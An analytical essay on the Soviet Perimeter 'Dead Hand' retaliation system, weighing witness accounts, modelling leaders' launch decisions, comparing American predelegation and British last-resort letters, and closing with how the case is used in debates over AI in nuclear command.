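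Belyakov himself said the proposal was not adopted because it had not received enough attention. His is the only explanation supported by a document from the time, and the state of the Soviet leadership makes it believable. Three general secretaries died between November 1982 and March 1985. Ustinov, by then defence minister, and Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, were on such bad terms in the early 1980s that papers prepared by the staff went unapproved or never reached the minister. According to Danilevich, the political leaders took no part in any nuclear exercise between 1972 and 1990.

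But neglect doesn't explain why the same government finished Perimeter in the years when the leadership was weakest. It also doesn't fit the accounts of Surikov, who described a formal presentation and a refusal by a marshal he named, and Yarynich, who described several rejected designs. Officials had evidently considered the fully automatic version and rejected it.

The sides in the dispute suggest that when Belyakov wrote that a proposal had received too little attention, he may have been describing a refusal he did not accept. Surikov, his director and Baklanov all belonged to the missile industry, and Belyakov ran the Central Committee department that oversaw it. Akhromeev, Korobushin and Danilevich, on the other side, were soldiers. Hines's witnesses complained that the industry built weapons the armed forces did not want, although Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had sponsored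 the study, was not persuaded that the industrialists had so much influence over the size of the arsenal. The General Staff had the final decision on how to use the weapons.

The dates are consistent with this but do not prove it. Akhromeev was first deputy chief of the General Staff until September 1984 and then its chief until 1988, so he could have rejected Surikov's trigger before or after Belyakov wrote. Surikov and Belyakov may even have been promoting different schemes. A complaint of neglect is documented, but neglect is a weaker explanation than fear of an accident.

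Danilevich also said the fully automatic version was not adopted because the Soviet Union had found better ways to guarantee retaliation. It had mobile missiles and submarines that an attacker would struggle to destroy, and several command centres that could each send the order. Missiles could be ready in seconds, which left time to gather a quorum of decision makers. He thought a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to cause unacceptable damage.

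If Danilevich was right, an automatic trigger would have added danger with very little benefit. Kalashnikov disagreed about the command system, saying that even in 1993 the improvements had done little to preserve the ability to retaliate after a first strike. Danilevich was also describing the position in 1992, when the newer mobile missiles had been in service for some years. His argument explains why nobody needed to revive the automatic trigger better than it explains why the General Staff originally rejected it.

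### Having an automatic mode and using it

Viktor Khalin, who led Perimeter's modernisation, has written that Russia now has the means to do roughly what Belyakov wanted. He said in the newspaper *Veteran Missileman* that the country's leaders have virtually reliable technical means of retaliating in both the automated and the automatic mode. According to The Insider, he wrote in 2026 that Object 1335 had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

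Khalin should know what the equipment could do when he left the project in 2010. But he was writing about capability, and he did not say that anyone had ordered the duty crews to run the system in automatic mode. A retired engineer would not necessarily know of such an order.

Podvig replied that the capability was not entirely new, because it had also existed in the 1980s. This seems to conflict with his 2006 statement that the Soviet Union had never built the automatic machine and that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. His 2026 article suggests a way to reconcile the two, which is that the equipment that checked the conditions could in principle also have sent the order. On this view, the Soviet Union had nearly everything it needed for an automatic system but kept a person between the warning light and the key. If Podvig instead meant that the finished circuit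 was in place, he has changed his mind.

In 2001, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* suggested something close to Khalin's claim, that the guaranteed-launch function might have been reserved for a superhardened command centre, but at a different mountain, Yamantau.

Much of the disagreement among the witnesses is about how far the automatic version got. An automatic trigger can be designed but not built, built but left disconnected, or working but never selected. Surikov said the work stopped before the system was implemented. Podvig now says the automatic mode was available but nobody operated the system that way. Korobushin said the system was in place but switched off until a crisis. Podvig and Korobushin both describe a system that would not launch anything by itself in peacetime. They differ on what the leaders would have chosen in a crisis, which cannot be determined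 from the equipment. Podvig told Khodorkovsky's sources that no document shows the Soviet system ever working fully automatically, but so few documents have become public that their silence is weak evidence without Belyakov's memorandum.

The distinction also affects who can object. In the 1980s, supporters of the automatic version had to win over the General Staff, and Akhromeev could stop them at a meeting in peacetime. If Khalin is right about the modern equipment, the leaders only need to select a mode, perhaps during a crisis with very few people present.

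Even a small chance that the leaders would choose the automatic mode could matter. Suppose that chance is one in ten in a crisis, and that the crew stops nine false launches in ten when the decision is left to it. The crew then stops only 81 per cent of false launches overall, and the risk of an accidental launch is 1.9 times what it would be without the automatic mode. If the crew instead fires 95 per cent of the time whatever has happened, the automatic mode raises the risk by about half of one per cent. Podvig expects the second kind of crew, so Khalin's announcement gives him little new reason for concern.

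## Whether a guaranteed reply made leaders less hasty

The choice between a human crew and an automatic system matters only once the leaders are dead or out of reach. Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter's main purpose was to restrain leaders who were still alive and unsure whether an alarm was real. A leader who expects to lose his means of retaliating within minutes has a reason to launch on a doubtful warning. If he is sure that retaliation will follow his death, he can wait to see whether any warheads explode.

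Zheleznyakov said Perimeter was meant "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists" by making revenge certain. Yarynich was more worried about mistakes. The leaders could answer an unclear radar signal by switching the system on, and if the signal turned out to be geese, the system would stand down.

### Ten minutes or six

Both versions assume that the leaders were short of time. Thompson puts the warning of a Pershing II attack at 10 to 15 minutes once the missiles had reached West Germany in December 1983. In January 1983, according to the National Security Archive (2018), the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov told the West German politician Hans-Jochen Vogel that the missiles could reach Soviet territory in "close to six minutes", compared with thirty for missiles fired from America.

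A ballistic missile flying 2,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from south-west Germany to Moscow, takes about √(2 × 2,000,000 / 9.8) seconds, or a little under eleven minutes. This estimate ignores the curve of the Earth and the time the engines burn. Thompson's figure therefore looks more like the whole flight time to Moscow, and the radars would have given less warning because they can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Andropov's six minutes is enough for only about 640 kilometres, but he was talking about Soviet territory in general, and he had a reason to choose a low figure because he was arguing against the deployment. Korobushin's ten minutes for a decision would have used up nearly all of an eleven-minute flight and lasted longer than a six-minute one.

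The leaders were also more willing than usual to believe an alarm. In 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was to make sure they did not miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike. In November 1983 Ustinov warned that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for an attack. Yesin, the former lieutenant in Cuba, recalled that during one of these exercises, Able Archer, his unit and other nuclear forces went on combat alert and the chief of the General Staff monitored the exercise constantly.

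A decree of August 1974 ordered Perimeter's command missile more than nine years before the Pershing II was deployed, so the Pershing II can't be the reason the Soviet Union started work on the system. But the deployment may well have made the leaders value Perimeter more by the time it was ready.

### How sure a leader has to be

The restraint argument can be written as a decision rule. Let p be the leader's estimate of the chance that an alarm is a real attack. If he launches on warning and the attack is real, he gets his retaliation, which is worth V to him. If the alarm is false, he has started a nuclear war, at a cost of C. If he waits, a false alarm costs him nothing, and after a real attack a reply still happens with chance s. Launching is the better choice when

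pV − (1 − p)C > psV

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + (1 − s)V).

If C = 100 and V = 20, figures chosen only for illustration, and a reply has a 20 per cent chance of happening after he waits, the leader should launch once he is about 86 per cent sure of an attack. If Perimeter raises that chance to 90 per cent, he should hold back until he is 98 per cent sure. The odds of a real attack must then be 50 to 1 instead of about 6 to 1, which requires evidence eight times as strong, because waiting now carries a 10 per cent risk of losing the reply instead of 80 per cent.

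Fear of an attack raises p without changing the threshold. Suppose an alarm is 100 times more likely during an attack than otherwise. A calm leader who had put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 would raise it to about 9 per cent after the alarm, and he would wait with or without Perimeter. A frightened leader who had put it at 1 in 10 would raise it to about 92 per cent. He would launch if s were 0.2 but wait if s were 0.9, so Perimeter could restrain a leader like him.

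How much he values revenge makes a large difference. These thresholds all use C = 100:

| Value placed on retaliating (V) | Threshold if s = 0.2 | Threshold if s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 86% | 98% |
| 200 | 38% | 83% |

A leader who sees little point in revenge hardly needs restraining. Perimeter makes the most difference to a vengeful leader, but even with it he would launch on a warning he thought 85 per cent reliable.

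The leader's restraint depends on what he believes s to be, and here Yarynich's two defences of Perimeter conflict. He said that the system was safe because the crew might refuse to fire, and also that the certainty of a reply made the leaders patient. But s can't be higher than the chance that the crew fires. If the crew launches half the time after a real attack, the threshold in the example is at most 91 per cent, and the frightened leader at 92 per cent launches on the warning after all. Taken alone, the restraint argument is a case for the automatic trigger, which the high command rejected.

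Leaders would also have needed to know the system well enough to trust it. Danilevich said they did not take part in any nuclear exercise between 1972 and 1990, so they had never practised waiting with Perimeter switched on.

### Who needed restraining

Brezhnev was probably close to the top row of the table. At the 1972 exercise where his hand trembled, the General Staff had scheduled three launches of intercontinental missiles with dummy warheads, so he had more reason for alarm than if the button had been a pretend one. Danilevich, whose testimony Hines and colleagues collected, watched from close by, next to the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, who stood beside Brezhnev. However, he told the story nearly twenty years later. At the same exercise, the leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industrial capacity.

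The prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, was not a hothead either. According to a witness quoted by Burr and Savranskaya, he opposed both pre-emption (striking an enemy who is preparing to strike) and launch on warning, and forbade officials even to discuss the question. The hotheads Zheleznyakov had in mind are easier to find among military leaders. In the 1960s Grechko and others in the military leadership wanted the means to pre-empt an American attack because they doubted that anything would survive to retaliate with. This is the same reasoning as in the formula with a low s. But Brezhnev renounced pre-emption in 1980, about five years before Perimeter entered service.

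By the early 1970s, before Perimeter existed, the Soviet Union had already settled on riding out an attack and then retaliating. Podvig thinks the preliminary command took a good deal of pressure off the leaders, because they could respond to an alarm without doing anything irreversible.

The restraint therefore predated Perimeter, but the system may have helped to preserve it. As American missiles became more accurate and their flight times shorter, a Soviet leader would have found it harder to believe that his forces could still retaliate if he waited. A protected bunker and a radio link that did not depend on cables gave him a reason to keep to the policy. This claim is more limited than Zheleznyakov's, and it fits the dates better.

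The Soviet Union went through the autumn of 1983 without Perimeter, which Thompson says came into service in 1985, after some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War. Yet he also writes, apparently giving Yarynich's view, that the system restrained the leaders well in the Cold War's hottest days. Neither Yarynich nor Zheleznyakov describes an occasion when the leaders switched it on and waited through an alarm.

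Their account of the motive is also retrospective. Yarynich had spent years helping to build a system for ordering nuclear war and would naturally prefer to remember it as a way of preventing one. Thompson does not explain Zheleznyakov's connection to the system. The idea does predate their interviews. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, the 2016 RAND study that contains the fault trees, cites Blair's 1995 book for the view that Perimeter would give generals enough confidence to accept it in place of pre-emption or launch on warning. But Blair had learned key details of the system from Yarynich, so he may have been repeating Yarynich's account.

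### An accident while waiting

A leader who switches Perimeter on to avoid a hasty launch also makes an accidental one possible. Barrett's fault trees include this as a separate path to war. An accidental launch requires a working system, a crisis in which the leaders activate it, an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow, a loss of the command links at about the same time, and an operator who lets the launch go ahead.

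Barrett illustrates the danger with an invented crisis over oil, gas and missile defence. Two days after Russian leaders secretly activate Perimeter, terrorists explode a nuclear weapon near Washington, and two minutes later another goes off near Moscow. The second blast sets off the sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters, which heavy traffic and cyberattacks have already weakened. The official in the bunker has an hour to decide whether to launch. Because the blast has also cut ordinary radio and television reception, he can't find out that Washington has been hit too, which would have suggested that America was not the attacker.

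Meteorites are another possible trigger in Barrett's tree. About eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT, and American satellites at first recorded one over the Pacific in October 1990 as a possible nuclear explosion. The chance of such an explosion within 50 kilometres of Moscow during a thirteen-day crisis is only around one in 230,000, because that area is about 15 millionths of the Earth's surface. Most of these objects break up too high to have much effect on the ground, and they give off no nuclear radiation, so a system that required radiation as well as light and pressure would reject them. Terrorists with a nuclear weapon are the more serious case, because no sensor could distinguish their explosion from an American one.

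The fault tree contains no probabilities, so it can't show whether Perimeter makes a crisis safer. That depends on what the leaders would have done without it. Suppose that in one crisis in a thousand, frightened leaders would act on a false alarm, but would wait if they trusted Perimeter. Suppose also that an obedient crew and imperfect sensors together cause an accidental launch in one crisis in 10,500. Perimeter then removes about ten times as much risk as it adds. If the leaders would have waited anyway, Perimeter only adds the risk of an accident.

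Barrett recognises both effects and reports that at least one school of thought in the West considers Perimeter less dangerous than launch on warning. Perimeter compares best when the leaders switch it on only after an alarm, because keeping it on throughout a crisis prolongs the added risk.

Other countries can increase this risk unintentionally. Barrett warns that if Russian operators know the United States has weapons for disrupting communications, they may be more likely to interpret a lost connection as part of an attack, even if a technical fault caused it.

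### Sure of revenge, and bolder

Leaders who no longer fear losing their ability to retaliate might also take more risks. If Perimeter halved the chance of a hasty launch in each crisis but led them to provoke more than twice as many crises, the total danger would rise.

Soviet officials believed something similar about the Americans. According to the Hines study, by the late 1960s they wanted to make sure American leaders never felt secure enough to impose their will in Europe "with impunity". As far as the interviews show, they did not apply the same reasoning to themselves.

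The objection is weaker for Perimeter than for a weapon that protects its owner. Missile defence, if it worked, would save some of a country's people, but a leader who starts a crisis with only Perimeter behind him still risks his own death and the deaths of the 80 million others Brezhnev heard about in 1972. Soviet conduct after 1985 does not support the objection either, since Moscow agreed in 1987 to destroy its medium-range missiles. But Mikhail Gorbachev came to power two months after Perimeter went on duty, and his leadership explains the change much better than Perimeter does.

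### A deterrent nobody announced

If Perimeter was meant to deter Washington, the Soviet leaders should have told Washington about it, because a system that American planners had never heard of could not discourage them from a decapitation strike. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the chief Soviet arms negotiator when the system was created, told Thompson that nobody had informed him of it. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the 1980s, had never heard of it either. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from the complaint in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* that a secret doomsday machine deters nobody.

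Yarynich and Zheleznyakov's account explains the silence about Perimeter. If the system was meant to deter people in Moscow, nobody in Washington needed to know about it. Barrett also infers that the most important audience may have been Russian.

But the Soviet military habitually kept secrets, even from its own diplomats, and would probably have said nothing about Perimeter whatever its purpose. Thompson doubts that habit alone can explain a silence that gave up so much. It may not have seemed like much to give up at the time, because Soviet officials already threatened publicly to answer any nuclear attack with everything they had, and could do so without describing the radio that would carry the order.

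Thompson also mentions a fear that the Americans would work out how to disable the system. This fear was reasonable, since a few command missiles and a buried antenna would have been tempting targets. But it better justifies hiding the equipment's location than hiding its existence. Navies, for example, announce that they have missile submarines but conceal where they are. Still, the Americans would have searched harder for the equipment once they knew it existed.

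Podvig's view of Perimeter suggests the most ordinary explanation for its secrecy, and it may be right. He told The Insider that the system is primarily a backup means of communication, and armed forces don't usually publicise those. This explains why the command missiles were secret. It is less convincing for the wider arrangement, because an enemy planning to kill the leaders ought to know that a bunker can still launch after they are dead.

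The secrecy is therefore modest evidence that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. It counts against deterring the adversary as the main purpose, but the Soviets could also have kept the system secret out of habit and fear of sabotage. Belyakov's 1985 proposal to notify the adversary of a fully automated system shows that at least one senior official saw value in an announcement.

Later Russian accounts nevertheless say that Perimeter served to deter enemies. A Russian article translated on the blog russiandefpolicy cites unnamed experts who rank the command-missile system among the most important factors that deterred an American nuclear attack. That is hard to believe, since Shultz did not know the system existed. Yesina also wrote in 2026 that the Soviet Union developed Perimeter for deterrence. These descriptions are better evidence of how Russia wants people to see the system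 now than of its role in the Cold War. Yarynich thought that publicity could give it a new use in deterring future enemies.

### Medvedev and the submarines

Sergey Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter was on combat duty, according to The Blaze's *Unintended consequences*. The best-known reference to the system came in the summer of 2025 from Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who was then deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council.

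Donald Trump had shortened Russia's deadline for ending its war against Ukraine from 50 days to 10. On 28 July Medvedev wrote that each new ultimatum was a step towards war. Trump called him a "failed former President" and told him to watch his words. Medvedev answered that Trump should remember how dangerous the "fabled 'Dead Hand'" could be, in DW's (2025) translation. In The Blaze's more literal version, he calls the Dead Hand "non-existent in nature" and mentions it alongside Trump's supposed favourite films about the walking dead. RFE/RL places the exchange on 31 July, while Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025) dates Medvedev's reply to the next morning.

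On 1 August Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", in case the statements were more than words. He did not say whether the submarines were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered, and the US Navy declined to comment. Axios described the order as Trump's first public military step to deter Russia since returning to office.

Three days later the Kremlin played down the move (Shelton, *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row*, 2025). Its spokesman urged caution with nuclear rhetoric and said Vladimir Putin's position was definitive (Meduza, *Kremlin spokesman says everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric*, 2025). In *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, Lavikainen (2025) considered the American signal surprisingly strong and useful against Russian nuclear coercion, though it was unclear what the order involved.

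Taken literally, Medvedev's threat did not fit the quarrel, because Perimeter is for answering a nuclear attack and Trump was threatening sanctions. Medvedev also does not control Russia's weapons, and he made the threat in a joke that half denied the system existed. It is almost no evidence of whether a guaranteed reply makes leaders bolder, because he had regularly made nuclear threats without mentioning the Dead Hand. In November 2026 he went further and wrote that massive non-nuclear attacks causing catastrophes could make a "preventive nuclear attack" by Russia possible, according to *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026). He added that Putin would weigh the consequences carefully first.

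## How the United States and Britain prepared for the same attack

The United States and Britain also had to plan for an attack that killed their leaders, but neither built a system like Perimeter. American presidents gave senior commanders advance permission to retaliate. British prime ministers write the order itself in advance, and each missile submarine carries a copy in a safe.

In his 1993 article on Perimeter, Blair claimed that the United States had its own version of the doomsday machine, which used less gadgetry and spread launch authority more widely. American commanders, he wrote, could order retaliation if they lost contact with the national authorities and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. By his account, such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. The presidential instructions were still secret when he wrote, but the government began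 to release them in 1998, so his account can be checked against them.

### Eisenhower's instructions

In April 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower gave advance permission to use nuclear weapons in air defence, mainly against incoming bombers. On 22 May 1957 he approved a much wider authorisation, which covered responses to attacks from the sea and attacks on American forces abroad, as well as retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. It would take effect only after he approved detailed instructions, which officials spent about two years drafting.

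The drafts worried some of their readers. In *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, reviewed one in 1958. The draft let a commander assume that any unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked whether it might belong to someone else during a war in the Middle East. The draft also counted a single submarine trying to slip into a major American port as an attack. It allowed authority to extend down to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower.

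Eisenhower thought giving such power to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out" (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

*Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, reproduces part of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instructions to the head of the Strategic Air Command. The commander needed the President's order to retaliate unless the President and the Defense Department could no longer communicate immediately. He also had to establish, by procedures the President had approved, that a nuclear attack had occurred. His authority lasted only until he could reach the President or a successor.

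The commander in the Atlantic had a looser test. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required him to work out every possible means of communication beforehand and be ready to use them all. Once he had established that communication was impossible, he could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States". The released text therefore let him infer a nuclear attack from the loss of communication alone, whereas Perimeter also requires explosions. Much of the document is still classified, however, and the missing passages may have required other evidence.

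### "This was dangerous"

President Lyndon Johnson approved an updated version, code-named Furtherance, in March 1964. It applied if the Soviet Union launched a surprise attack, nobody could reach the President or his successors, and commanders could confirm nuclear explosions on American territory, according to the National Security Archive (2018). Perimeter's conditions were almost the same. Under Furtherance, commanders could launch an all-out attack on every country allied with Moscow or Beijing except Yugoslavia, even if that country had taken no part in the Soviet attack.

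Other limits applied before that point. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, summarised them in a September 1964 memorandum that the National Security Archive later published. A senior commander had to make every effort to consult the President first, if this was "consistent with the preservation of his command". An officer who believed that missiles were about to hit his headquarters could therefore stop trying. If the Soviet Union attacked only American forces overseas, commanders could strike the attackers but could not automatically strike Soviet territory.

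In October 1968 Johnson's advisers told him that the plan was too rigid. It called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the original attack had been conventional or an accident (Burr, 2012, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*). "This was dangerous," said Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser. The next day Johnson approved changes that allowed a limited reply against the country responsible, and a non-nuclear reply to a conventional attack.

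Until then, the American instructions allowed almost no choice of target, as did the Soviet system of radioing launch orders from a command missile. An American commander who followed his instructions had very little to decide except whether the conditions held.

### Aircraft, and missiles that carried a message

From 3 February 1961, the Strategic Air Command kept a command post in the air at all times so that a commander with permission to retaliate could survive an attack. It was nicknamed Looking Glass because it mirrored the command post on the ground. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) records that the continuous flights ended on 24 July 1990, after more than 281,000 flying hours without an accident. About 258,000 hours passed between those dates, so the total is consistent with one aircraft always being in the air and some flights overlapping.

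A general or an admiral commanded the staff on board. From 1967 airborne crews could also launch Minuteman missiles by radio if the launch centres on the ground had been destroyed. Looking Glass covered the missile field at Whiteman in Missouri, and four more aircraft stood ready on the ground to cover the other missile fields or serve as spares, according to the National Park Service's *The Airborne Command Post System*. In an emergency these command aircraft took off ahead of the planes carrying nuclear weapons.

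Accounts differ on what the general could decide. In the FAS description, Looking Glass guaranteed that the forces would act only as the President dictated. Thompson writes that the crews had both the authority and the means to launch. Both can be true if the President had set the terms in advance. The 1968 instructions to the main nuclear commanders set out how their personal authority would pass to others if they were unavailable. The general in the air was an obvious person to receive it, but this is an inference, since the released documents do not name him.

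The United States had command missiles before the Soviet Union did. It developed the Emergency Rocket Communications System in 1961, thirteen years before the Soviet decree that began work on Perimeter's command missiles. According to Cortino and Murphy's *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026), the system was to broadcast launch codes to the operating centres if the leaders could not send an order any other way. People at the centres still had to act on the broadcast, whereas Perimeter's signal fires the silo missiles directly.

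The Americans also built seismic and radiation sensors that could detect nuclear explosions anywhere in the world. They therefore had most of Perimeter's parts, but Thompson writes that they never joined them into one system because they feared an accident. He cites no document for this motive. Another possible explanation is that they had less need for such a system, because a general in an aircraft could try one base after another by radio and was harder to hit than a bunker.

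Thompson also contrasts Soviet secrecy with American openness, since the United States told the Soviet Union all about Looking Glass. But it told nobody about predelegation, the authority given to commanders in advance, which made the aircraft more than a radio relay. When Barry Goldwater raised the subject in the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. Bundy advised him to make a statement, but Johnson never corrected the record, and the arrangement became known only in the early 1980s.

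### The letter in the safe

A few dozen warheads could destroy Britain's government and most of its military headquarters, so spreading authority among commanders on land would not help much. British nuclear weapons are now all on four submarines, and Britain has kept at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times since 1969. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) describes how the country controls these weapons. Gower is a retired rear admiral who was the defence ministry's senior policy officer for nuclear command.

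In Britain, only the prime minister can authorise a launch. In a crisis, the prime minister may nominate deputies to take over the decision if he or she dies. The armed forces have no formal part in the decision. Earlier, when bombers carried Britain's nuclear weapons, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command could release them as a last resort, under predelegation similar to the American kind.

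Shortly after taking office, each British prime minister writes a letter for the captains of the Trident submarines to open if an attack has destroyed the government. Every submarine carries an identical handwritten copy in a safe inside another safe, according to Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*. The options are said to include retaliating, holding fire, joining the United States "if it is still there", sailing to Australia, or leaving the choice to the captain.

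Nobody outside government can check what prime ministers have chosen. In July 2026, as Andy Burnham was replacing Keir Starmer, a journalist asked the defence ministry for documents on the options and on any plan to release old letters. The ministry held none, Pashby (2026) reports in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*. The Cabinet Office administers the letters, and officials do not keep them once a new set replaces them.

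Before opening the letter, a captain must complete a long process that Gower calls complex and exhaustive. A submarine on patrol does not transmit, because that could reveal its position, so the captain can only listen. According to Arms Control Wonk (2007), one of the last tests is to check over several days whether the BBC's morning radio news programme, *Today*, has gone silent. The procedure used to be quicker. Under a 1983 Cabinet Office brief, the captain would open a letter from the fleet's commander after four hours without any naval broadcast from Britain, or if there was evidence of a nuclear attack. That letter gave the conditions for opening the prime minister's.

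Waiting makes a crew much less likely to mistake a broken transmitter for an attack. Suppose breakdowns last six hours on average, and the chance of a repair in the next hour is the same however long the transmitter has been down. About half of all breakdowns would then last longer than four hours, but only about six in a million would last longer than three days. Waiting would not reveal a fault in the submarine's own receivers, but a crew that could still hear French or Irish stations would know its radio worked.

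The officers in the Soviet bunker had perhaps an hour to act, by Thompson's account. A British submarine captain can take days, because the submarine is very hard to find and its missiles should survive that long. The Soviet Union could in principle have put a letter in each of its own missile submarines. But a British submarine sails with everything it needs to fire, and has no electronic locks that require a code from outside. The Soviet General Staff had spent years making sure that nobody could fire without its codes, and would probably have found that arrangement intolerable.

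### The designs side by side

| | Perimeter | American predelegation, 1959–1968 | British letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides once the leaders are dead | A duty crew, by most accounts | A senior commander | The dead prime minister, or the captain if the letter leaves it open |
| When permission is given | In a crisis or after an alarm | In peacetime, as a standing instruction | Soon after the prime minister takes office |
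| What must be confirmed | Explosions and a dead line to the General Staff, checked by machines | An attack and no contact with the President or a successor, checked by officers | The loss of the government, checked by the captain |
| Whether it can be withdrawn | A surviving line keeps the decision in Moscow | The President could rewrite it, and it lapsed once contact returned | A new letter replaces it, and a living prime minister can overrule it |

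None of the three countries could recall a missile after launch. The United States could stop part of its reply by calling back its bombers before they reached their targets, and commanders had to warn the crews that this might happen. Britain cannot stop part of its reply in this way. Gower writes that advisers would tell a prime minister who had doubts to delay a firing order until the last safe moment, because a cancellation might not arrive.

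The British arrangement also has a gap when the government changes, because the old letters stay in force until the new ones arrive on board. If an attack killed a new prime minister in the first weeks, the captain of the boat on patrol would presumably open a letter from that prime minister's predecessor.

### How well Blair's comparison holds

Blair was right about both the conditions and the machinery, and he described the conditions five years before the government released its first documents on the subject. His dates are less certain. The released instructions run from the 1950s to 1968, and Burr could not establish whether Richard Nixon kept Johnson's final version.

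"More distribution" of authority is also correct, though few people held that authority in peacetime. Spreading authority serves the same purpose as Perimeter's bunker and sensors. If seven commanders each had an even chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be over 99 per cent, and a single bunker would have to be almost indestructible to match that. The calculation assumes that the commanders would not all be killed together, and the aircraft were meant to prevent that.

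In one respect Blair understated the American arrangement, which gave commanders wider authority than any account of Perimeter describes. Perimeter is for use when the leaders are dead or cut off. Eisenhower's commanders could also act when there was no time for the President to decide, and in some cases they could answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

### What is known of American practice now

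Blair presumed in 1993 that predelegation was still in force. Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether it had survived or been replaced by plans to protect the President's successors.

Cortino and Murphy's May 2026 account of the current system doesn't mention predelegation. They describe an "always/never" rule, under which the forces must always be able to carry out a President's launch order and must never launch without presidential authority. This rule would allow predelegation, because a President can give that authority in advance, as Eisenhower did with his commanders.

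The United States still has the equipment to respond after an attack on Washington. The Navy's E-6B aircraft took over the Looking Glass mission in 1998 and can still launch land-based missiles, and the Air Force is replacing the launch equipment on board. Cortino and Murphy also write that at least one of the four larger E-4B command aircraft is always in the air, but more probably one is always ready to take off.

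### Which design gives up more control

American predelegation gave up more political control than Perimeter did, at least until a crisis began. The permission was always in force, and its conditions were written instructions that a commander could misread or ignore. American physical barriers were weak. Thompson reports that after Robert McNamara ordered locks for nuclear weapons in 1962, the Strategic Air Command set all the codes to strings of zeros, and the Defense Department did not find out until 1977. A Soviet duty crew that went mad in peacetime could not launch, because nobody had sent the preliminary command.

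Once the Soviet leaders had sent advance permission to launch, their system left less room for restraint than the American one. An American general could question other bases, wait and, after 1968, choose a small retaliatory strike. The Soviet crew relied on a panel for its information, and its order would launch all the surviving silo-based missiles.

Which risk is greater over the years therefore depends on how often crises happen. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of seven American commanders had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of wrongly using his authority, or about 1 in 14,000 for all seven together. Suppose also that Perimeter with an obedient crew had a 1 in 10,500 chance of an accidental launch each time the leaders switched it on. Perimeter would then be the safer design unless they switched it on more often than about once every sixteen months. American commanders would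 also be more likely to make a mistake in a crisis, but the Soviet Union did not have a crisis of that kind every sixteen months.

The British prime minister keeps more control over whether to retaliate than either superpower's leader, since the letter can forbid it altogether. But the prime minister has almost no control over the means of launching, because no lock on the submarine would stop a captain and crew who agreed to fire without opening the letter or against its instructions.

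## What the case is used to argue about AI in nuclear command

Perimeter is often cited in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons. Some writers use it to predict that frightened governments will hand the launch decision to machines. Others use it as evidence against this, because the Soviet government was afraid and still kept officers in the decision. Both sides often describe the system more simply than the evidence allows.

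### Fear of losing the ability to reply

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) uses Perimeter as its main historical example in arguing that the more a country doubts it could retaliate after a first strike, the more likely it is to accept risky automation. A country that trusts its forces to survive gains little from a faster machine and would still risk an accident, but one that expects to lose its leaders and communications in the first minutes may think an accident is a smaller danger than being unable to retaliate.

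The Soviet case fits, since Soviet planners doubted they could launch more than a small fraction of their missiles after an American strike. But the United States and Britain prepared for the same kind of attack and relied on generals in aircraft and captains in submarines. Vulnerability explains why a government wants somebody or something to act in its leaders' place, but not why it would choose a machine. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime that fears a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can keep control of them.

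They also see the pressure in China. By their account, American officials worry more about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack because they doubt that their sensors would detect a sudden strike in time. China has invested in AI decision aids partly for this reason. If the theory is right, the pressure should weaken as China's arsenal grows from roughly 600 warheads to a projected 1,500 by 2035. In *Nukes and AI*, a discussion published by ChinaTalk, the participants similarly argued that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

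### An American Dead Hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (August 2019) proposed that the United States consider an automated response system based on AI. They argued that the time to respond to an attack was shrinking. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a submarine-launched ballistic missile takes about 15. They expected hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly at five times the speed of sound, to leave the president six minutes at most.

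Under their proposal, the president would choose in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The AI system would then detect an attack, select the response the president had approved for it and order the launch. They recognised that this went well beyond Perimeter, because the system itself would assess the attack.

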